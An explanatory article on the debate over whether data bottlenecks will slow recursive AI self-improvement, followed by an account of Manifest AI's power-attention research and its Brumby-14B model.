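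A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts (1 − 0.9^30). On average, it will produce three correct solutions to learn from, without anyone having to write them. In tests on competition mathematics and programming, performance improved in both, with the larger gain in mathematics. But the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and the method requires a way to score the answers.

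AI has since gone far beyond competition problems. In November 2026, work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof rules out any version of the data objection in which a model can never do more than the people who made its training data. It is much weaker evidence against Reed, because mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* identifies the evaluator, the part of the loop that judges whether a change is an improvement, as the recurring bottleneck across the field. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers, summarised in *AutoDataBench* (2026), supports this. It ranked the signals that self-improving systems rely on, with formal checkers among the strongest and a model's opinion of its own work among the weakest, and found that systems with stronger signals had demonstrated more improvement.

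People still have to build the problems and the checkers. Much recent training takes place in reinforcement learning environments, artificial settings where a model is rewarded for doing a task well. According to Reed, an engineer at Mechanize, one supplier, spends about a week building an environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, who runs another supplier, told Transformer for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the supply of environments. His company builds environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and it can hire only so many of the skilled attackers it needs to design them. He said that going too fast would "just produce slop".

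AI systems have begun to do some of this work themselves. Meta's *Autodata* is an automatic "data scientist" that creates training data, and Meta suggests that synthetic data could be harder than human-written data and cover more rare cases. *AutoDataBench* tests whether an AI agent can write data that improves another model, and uses an executable checker to decide whether that model has solved a task. AutoBencher writes test questions, and models made 22 percent more errors on them than on existing tests, though it is easier to find questions that a model gets wrong than to find important ones. These projects are evidence against the view that people must build every dataset, but they don't show that an AI can choose what to learn next in a field where it cannot verify the results.

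### Forethought's reply

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. Forethought expects AI to automate AI research first, then improve software very quickly inside data centres, and only then learn the rest of the economy's jobs, using a new learning method that needs no more examples than a person does.

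Its main argument that the last step should work is that a learning algorithm can transfer to new tasks even when a trained network cannot. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games. The transformer was designed for text and later worked for images and sound. The human brain evolved for hunting but can also do string theory. A learning method that AI systems invent for digital tasks should therefore also transfer to other work.

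Of these cases, only the brain learns a messy job from a few examples. AlphaZero moved between board games that have exact rules and a clear winner, and it could play unlimited games against itself. Transformers needed huge amounts of data in each new area. Evolution shaped the brain through contact with the real world, which Reed thinks a data centre lacks. He asks how automated researchers could choose between two learning methods without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Forethought would develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as accounting software and government computer systems, and add a few real tasks. The plan is sensible, but nobody has carried it out yet.

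Forethought does expect data to slow the explosion in two ways. The first is what it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, the only training material about it would be the AI's own few papers, and models that learn slowly might be worse at using the new design than the old one. The second is a limit on data quality. Companies now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations or by copying software that people have built, but an AI better than any expert would have to make better data from scratch.

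According to Forethought, neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each step still takes half as long as the one before.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the first step took its normal time, the second took twice as long as expected and the third four times as long, each would take 12 months and there would be no acceleration. This could happen if results became harder to check as the work moved further beyond human ability. Forethought thinks that checking will remain easier than solving, which is plausible in mathematics and software but much less certain for a business strategy or a research programme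 whose value takes years to become clear.

Forethought also concedes two reasons to doubt that a takeoff is near. It thinks a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place, since there is plenty of data on coding but little that demonstrates good research judgement. It also says that a shortage of computing power could "very plausibly" block the explosion, because some software advances help only in larger training runs.

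The two sides also disagree about how long it takes to gather data from workplaces. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would give an AI about 300 years of experience of a job. It guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to add several years. Companies may also refuse to hand over data that gives them a competitive advantage. Forethought responds that AI companies could pay them well or train a system for their exclusive use.

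### How close it looks in late 2026

AI already speeds up AI research considerably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though this does not necessarily mean that research progress has increased by the same factor. Anthropic says "we are not there yet" on full recursive self-improvement, which it considers not inevitable but says could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

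In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance at 60 percent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He calls this a reluctant view. Clark has a stake in the forecast because his company is trying to build such systems, but he also has unusually good knowledge of their progress. Even if he is right, such a system would not necessarily build its successor too quickly for humans to react.

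The best recent evidence on the other side comes from the research group Epoch AI, which published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* in November 2026. It gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is especially relevant to self-improvement because a system that cannot recognise better work will choose the wrong examples to learn from. However, the test covers only one organisation's tasks, and the models did not score badly in absolute terms. Against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

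As of late 2026, no AI improves itself too fast for people to react, so the event in Buckman's title has not happened. His claim that "we aren't close" is harder to defend, because models can generate useful training data wherever a program can check it, and they do a growing share of the research that produces new models. They still lack dependable judgement about which results and which problems matter, and nobody knows whether that will take a few more rounds of training or a new idea. In Transformer's account of the debate, one side's estimate is months and the other's is perhaps five or 20 years.

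Buckman's later interviews don't make clear where he now stands. The published topics of TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman* (2025) and Machine Minds' *The Missing Architecture Behind Autonomous AI with Jacob Buckman* include neither self-improvement nor AI risk. In the Machine Minds episode, he discusses a different obstacle, current models' difficulty working on one task for hours or days, and attributes it to their architecture.

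## Manifest AI and the search for a replacement for attention

Buckman and Gelada founded Manifest AI, an open-source research lab, in 2023. Its stated mission is to build a neural network that models "all human output". A person's work over several years is far longer than anything a language model normally processes at once, so the company focuses on extending context, the text or other input a model can use when making a prediction. SF Compute, which rents out computing time, provided resources for Manifest AI's main paper.

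### Why long contexts are expensive

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers compare each new token with all earlier ones. A layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's query by an earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. It then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and uses the results as weights in an average of the values. A score of 5 gets about 55 times as much weight as a score of 1, so the layer can pick out one relevant word from a long passage.

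In attention, the thousandth token takes a thousand comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons in total and a text of 2,000 tokens takes about 2 million, so doubling the context quadruples the work. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. This cache is the transformer's state, and it grows with every token. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation, uses graphics processors more efficiently but makes as many comparisons.

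Linear attention, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the growth by removing the exponential. Suppose each query, key and value is a single number. Two earlier tokens have keys 2 and 3 and values 5 and 7, and the new query is 4. Multiplying the query by each token's key and value and adding the results gives 4 × 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 × 7 = 124. The model can get the same answer by first adding up the keys times the values, 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, and then multiplying that sum by the query. It only has to store the sum, however many tokens it has read. With real keys and values, which are lists of numbers, the sum is a table of fixed size.

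### Fast, but "somewhat useless"

For a text of 65,536 tokens and keys of 64 numbers, linear attention takes roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic that ordinary attention does. Yet early linear transformers trained more slowly than ordinary ones, because graphics processors work best on large matrix multiplications, and updating a state one token at a time requires a long series of small operations.

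Buckman and Gelada (2024) gave the company's first answer in *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All*. They cut the text into chunks, used the comparison method inside each chunk, and passed a state from one chunk to the next. Yutao Sun and colleagues had used a similar chunked form in their Retentive Network in 2023. Buckman and Gelada's version was faster than FlashAttention at every context length and model size they tried, using copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on one Nvidia H100 processor.

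The linear transformers did not learn as well, though. Buckman and Gelada trained linear and ordinary versions of GPT-2 for 24 hours on eight H100s, using articles that averaged about 500 tokens. Context beyond about 1,000 tokens could therefore add little except irrelevant text. Ordinary GPT-2 learned to ignore this text and ended with similar prediction errors at every longer context length. The linear version became less stable and ended with larger errors as the context grew. Buckman and Gelada conceded that this made the linear transformers "somewhat useless" and left the remedy to later work.

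### Power attention

Manifest AI's remedy was to raise each score to a power p instead of using the exponential. It published this method in August 2024 as the "symmetric power transformer" and later named the operation power attention. Squaring makes attention more selective than plain linear attention, since scores of 5 and 1 become weights of 25 and 1. An even power also makes every weight zero or positive, which the usual averaging formula requires.

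The squared score can still be split into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key, so the model can keep a state of fixed size. Take q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1):

1. The direct score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and its square is 25.
2. Multiplying every entry of q by every entry of q gives (1, 2, 2, 4). Doing the same to k gives (9, 3, 3, 1).
3. The ordinary score of these longer lists is 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25, as before.
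4. The two middle entries are always equal, so one of them can go if the other is multiplied by √2. The lists become (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and the score is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

With keys of 64 numbers, the full expansion has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the shortened one has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080. With the shortened one, the state holds 2,080 × 64 = 133,120 numbers for each attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run side by side). An ordinary KV cache adds 128 numbers per token, so it passes that size after 1,040 tokens.

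Higher powers save a larger share of the entries but still need a very large state. At p = 4 the expansion has 766,480 entries, and the KV cache would not reach the same size until about 383,000 tokens. For a model with 124 million parameters, the state takes 39 megabytes at p = 2 and 14 gigabytes at p = 4. The setting in between, p = 3, is not usable because odd powers can give negative attention weights.

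The original symmetric power transformer matched an ordinary transformer on contexts of 4,096 tokens with p = 4. In *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers*, Kumar, Buckman and colleagues (2025) trained it on contexts of up to 65,536 tokens and found that it fell behind as the context grew. The problem was worse at p = 2, where they tested up to 8,192 tokens. They suspected that the state was filling up, because the model added information to it and never removed any.

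Their solution was gating, a technique from earlier linear models. Before adding a new token, the model multiplies the state by a number between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the token. If that number were 0.9 each time, information would fade to about 35 percent of its original strength after ten tokens. The model can keep the number near 1 to retain information or lower it to discard information faster. Gating closed the gap with ordinary attention. Letting the model also adjust the rotations that encode each token's position improved the results further, and a model trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens still worked well on sequences of up to 65,536. Kumar and colleagues ran the slower, quadratic form to avoid writing specialised processor code, so these experiments did not show how fast the method could be.

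### Balancing weights and state

*Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) argues for a larger state. It divides a model's computation into operations that use its weights, which store information from training, and operations that use its state, which stores information from the current context. Both kinds improve predictions. If a model uses 100 times as much computation on weights as on state, doubling the state adds only about 1 percent to the total, so not doubling it would be wasteful. The paper concludes that the ratio of weight computation to state computation should be fairly close to 1:1.

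For GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, they calculated these ratios of weight computation to state computation:

| Context length in tokens | Ordinary attention | Linear attention | Attention to the last 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8:1 | 30:1 | 8:1 |
| 8,192 | 1:1 | 30:1 | 1:1 |
| 65,536 | 1:8 | 30:1 | 1:1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1:125 | 30:1 | 1:1 |

Ordinary attention uses too much computation on its state at long contexts, while linear attention uses too little at any length. Power attention with p = 2 makes linear attention's state about 32 times larger without adding weights, which should bring the ratio of weight computation to state computation from 30:1 to roughly 1:1.

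The argument against extreme ratios is convincing, but the evidence for 1:1 is thin. Gelada and colleagues compared three models with about the same total computation, and the most balanced one did best. They varied the state size by changing the context length, so the models also differed in how much text they could use.

The last column of the table suggests a simpler solution, letting the model attend only to recent tokens. Gelada and colleagues rejected this because such models made poor use of what they read. A 12-layer model with a 32-token window can in principle pass information across 384 tokens, but its predictions stopped improving after about 100. A linear model with a state of the same size kept improving up to 1,024 tokens. Ordinary attention's state can also be shrunk by having heads share keys and values, or by using attention in only some layers. Gelada and colleagues expected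 these methods to have the same weakness but did not test them, which is a significant gap because power attention has to compete with them too.

### How much faster, and at what

The shortened expansion has an irregular shape that graphics processors handle badly. The company's code therefore divides the full expansion into square tiles and skips only the tiles that duplicate others. With tiles 8 entries wide, the number of entries rises only slightly, from 2,080 to 2,304, and the work is divided into regular blocks.

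Gelada and colleagues timed this code against FlashAttention on an Nvidia A100 processor, with 8 sequences at once, 12 heads and p = 2. At 65,536 tokens, power attention processed 3.3 times as many tokens per second with heads of size 64 and 8.6 times as many with heads of size 32. Smaller heads help because halving the head size cuts the state to about an eighth but only halves the work of ordinary attention. The timings cover only the attention operation, and a complete model would gain less because its other layers take as long as before.

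They also trained three versions of RWKV, an existing linear model, on documents of 65,536 tokens. One kept RWKV's own linear attention, one used ordinary attention and one used power attention. For a given amount of computation, the power version predicted text best. The original RWKV gained almost nothing from context beyond 2,000 tokens. The version with ordinary attention used context well but needed so much computation per step that it completed far fewer steps.

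The paper is frank about the limits of this result:

- A context of 65,536 tokens is far longer than the best use of the available computation would call for, so the result is no reason to use power attention on this text.
- The experiments measured only how well models predicted ordinary text, not whether they could do useful tasks.
- With enough computation, ordinary attention should overtake power attention because its state is larger.

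Another experiment in the paper fits the company's thesis less well. Lengthening the context improved predictions, but nearly all of the improvement came from processing more tokens in each training step. Cutting the same text into a larger batch of short pieces worked almost as well. Gelada and colleagues attributed this to the text, which is mostly predictable from the preceding few words, and proposed studying reasoning, tool use, audio and video instead. Long context may well matter more in those areas, but they had not yet shown that it does.

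### Brumby-14B-Base

In October 2025 Manifest AI released Brumby-14B-Base, its largest test of the idea. The company took Alibaba's open transformer Qwen3-14B, replaced its attention layers with the company's alternative, by then called power retention, and retrained the model. The retraining took 60 hours on 32 H100 GPUs and cost about $4,000.

Critics objected that it was misleading to present the $4,000 cost of converting Qwen3 into Brumby as the cost of training a 14-billion-parameter model, because Brumby inherited most of its abilities from Qwen3 and the figure left out what Alibaba had spent. Buckman acknowledged to VentureBeat that the price was possible only when starting from an existing transformer, and that nobody could train Brumby from scratch for that amount.

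The conversion was cheap, but that is weak evidence for power retention in particular, because other models had already been converted to linear attention at low cost. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted several Qwen2.5 models, including one with 72 billion parameters for less than $2,000. They copied the original weights, trained each new layer to imitate the attention layer it replaced, and then trained the whole model to imitate the original's predictions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, their best 7-billion-parameter model kept 92 percent of the original's score above chance.

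Manifest AI also said that Brumby performed on a par with transformers of similar size. Its published scores against Qwen3-14B are mixed:

| Test | Brumby | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Brumby leads by 8 points in mathematics but trails by 18 and 19 points on the other two tests, so "parity" is too generous a description of these results. It is also unclear from the scores how much of the difference comes from the architecture and how much from the extra training. Mathematical text in the retraining data might explain the gain, and more training might recover some of the losses. Retraining Qwen3 on the same data with its attention left in place would have helped to separate the two effects. All three tests use fairly short prompts, where a fixed-size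 state has little advantage. Brumby is good evidence that a large transformer can lose its attention layers and remain a capable model, but these scores don't show that it is better at long tasks.

### Memory and architecture

Buckman gave several interviews around this time, including one for the podcast Eye On A.I. in November 2025 titled *Why the Future of AI Won't Be Built on Transformers*. He argues that AI needs long-term memory to do extended work, and that current architectures make such memory too expensive. His biography on Deep Tech Week also presents longer context as a way to overcome unreliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This is plausible for errors caused by losing track of earlier work, but less so for errors about facts that were never in the model's context.

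In the published summary of his interview with TWIML AI, the promised speedups are more than 10 times in training and 100 times in use. These are the company's own figures and exceed the measurements in the 2025 paper, although the paper includes a prediction of gains from better code. The 100-times figure is believable at long contexts because a model generating text spends much of its time reading its state from memory. At 65,536 tokens, an ordinary KV cache is about 63 times as large as power attention's state with heads of size 64, and about 248 times as large with heads of size 32.

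This saving limits what the model can recall. A transformer can look up a name or number from 50,000 tokens earlier because its KV cache keeps a separate entry for every token, whereas a fixed-size state has to blend all the tokens together. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this loss of access to individual items as the basic trade-off in linear attention. Goldstein and colleagues found that their converted models had limitations on complex tasks with long sequences, and that a converted reasoning model gained less than the original from writing longer answers. Power attention's larger state should reduce the problem, but average prediction error is a poor test of whether it does, because few words in ordinary text depend on recalling one exact detail from far back.

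Buckman seems to accept that the benefit depends on the data. According to a machine-made interview summary on Summify, he said that internet text often favours short contexts and that records of people's activity over time would benefit most. Such records fit the company's mission better than the web documents used in its experiments.

In his interview with Machine Minds, Buckman also discussed the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat hand-designed ones. Buckman wants to avoid ad hoc fixes that will not last, and advises founders to work on the most important bottleneck. He expects better architectures to increase investment in AI, presumably because cheaper use would create more demand.

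### Independent work and adoption

Other researchers had tried powers in place of the exponential before Manifest AI, whose 2025 paper cites earlier variants by Simran Arora, Praneeth Kacham and their colleagues. Mongaras and Larson (2026) provided some support for the approach in *2Mamba2Furious*, which added a squared score, equivalent to p = 2, to a simplified version of Mamba-2, a well-known linear model. Using models of about 300 and 700 million parameters, they reported accuracy close to that of ordinary attention. They also added Mamba-2's components to plain linear attention one at a time. A learned decay, which does the same job as gating, helped most, reducing the prediction error from 3.13 to 2.88. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' earlier finding. When Mongaras and Larson used the full exponential instead of the square, their model beat ordinary attention but needed a KV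 cache again.

Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026), in *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*, used the same shortened expansion to approximate ordinary attention rather than replace it. The exponential equals an infinite sum of powers, and adding the first four terms, from the zeroth power to the third, matched ordinary attention about as closely as 16-bit numbers can represent. With heads of size 64, the state holds about 3.1 million numbers, so it is smaller than a KV cache only beyond about 24,000 tokens. Their tests checked whether the method reproduces attention's output and saves memory and time, not whether a model trained with it performs well.

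Both papers test the mathematics, not Manifest AI's models or code. The company has made adoption easy with a free Python package, "retention", and a converted programming model, PowerCoder. In May 2026, Deep Tech Week's speaker listing still described Buckman as chief executive and promoted PowerCoder along with Vidrial, the company's toolkit for writing fast processor code. There is no public sign that a leading AI developer has built a model on power retention.
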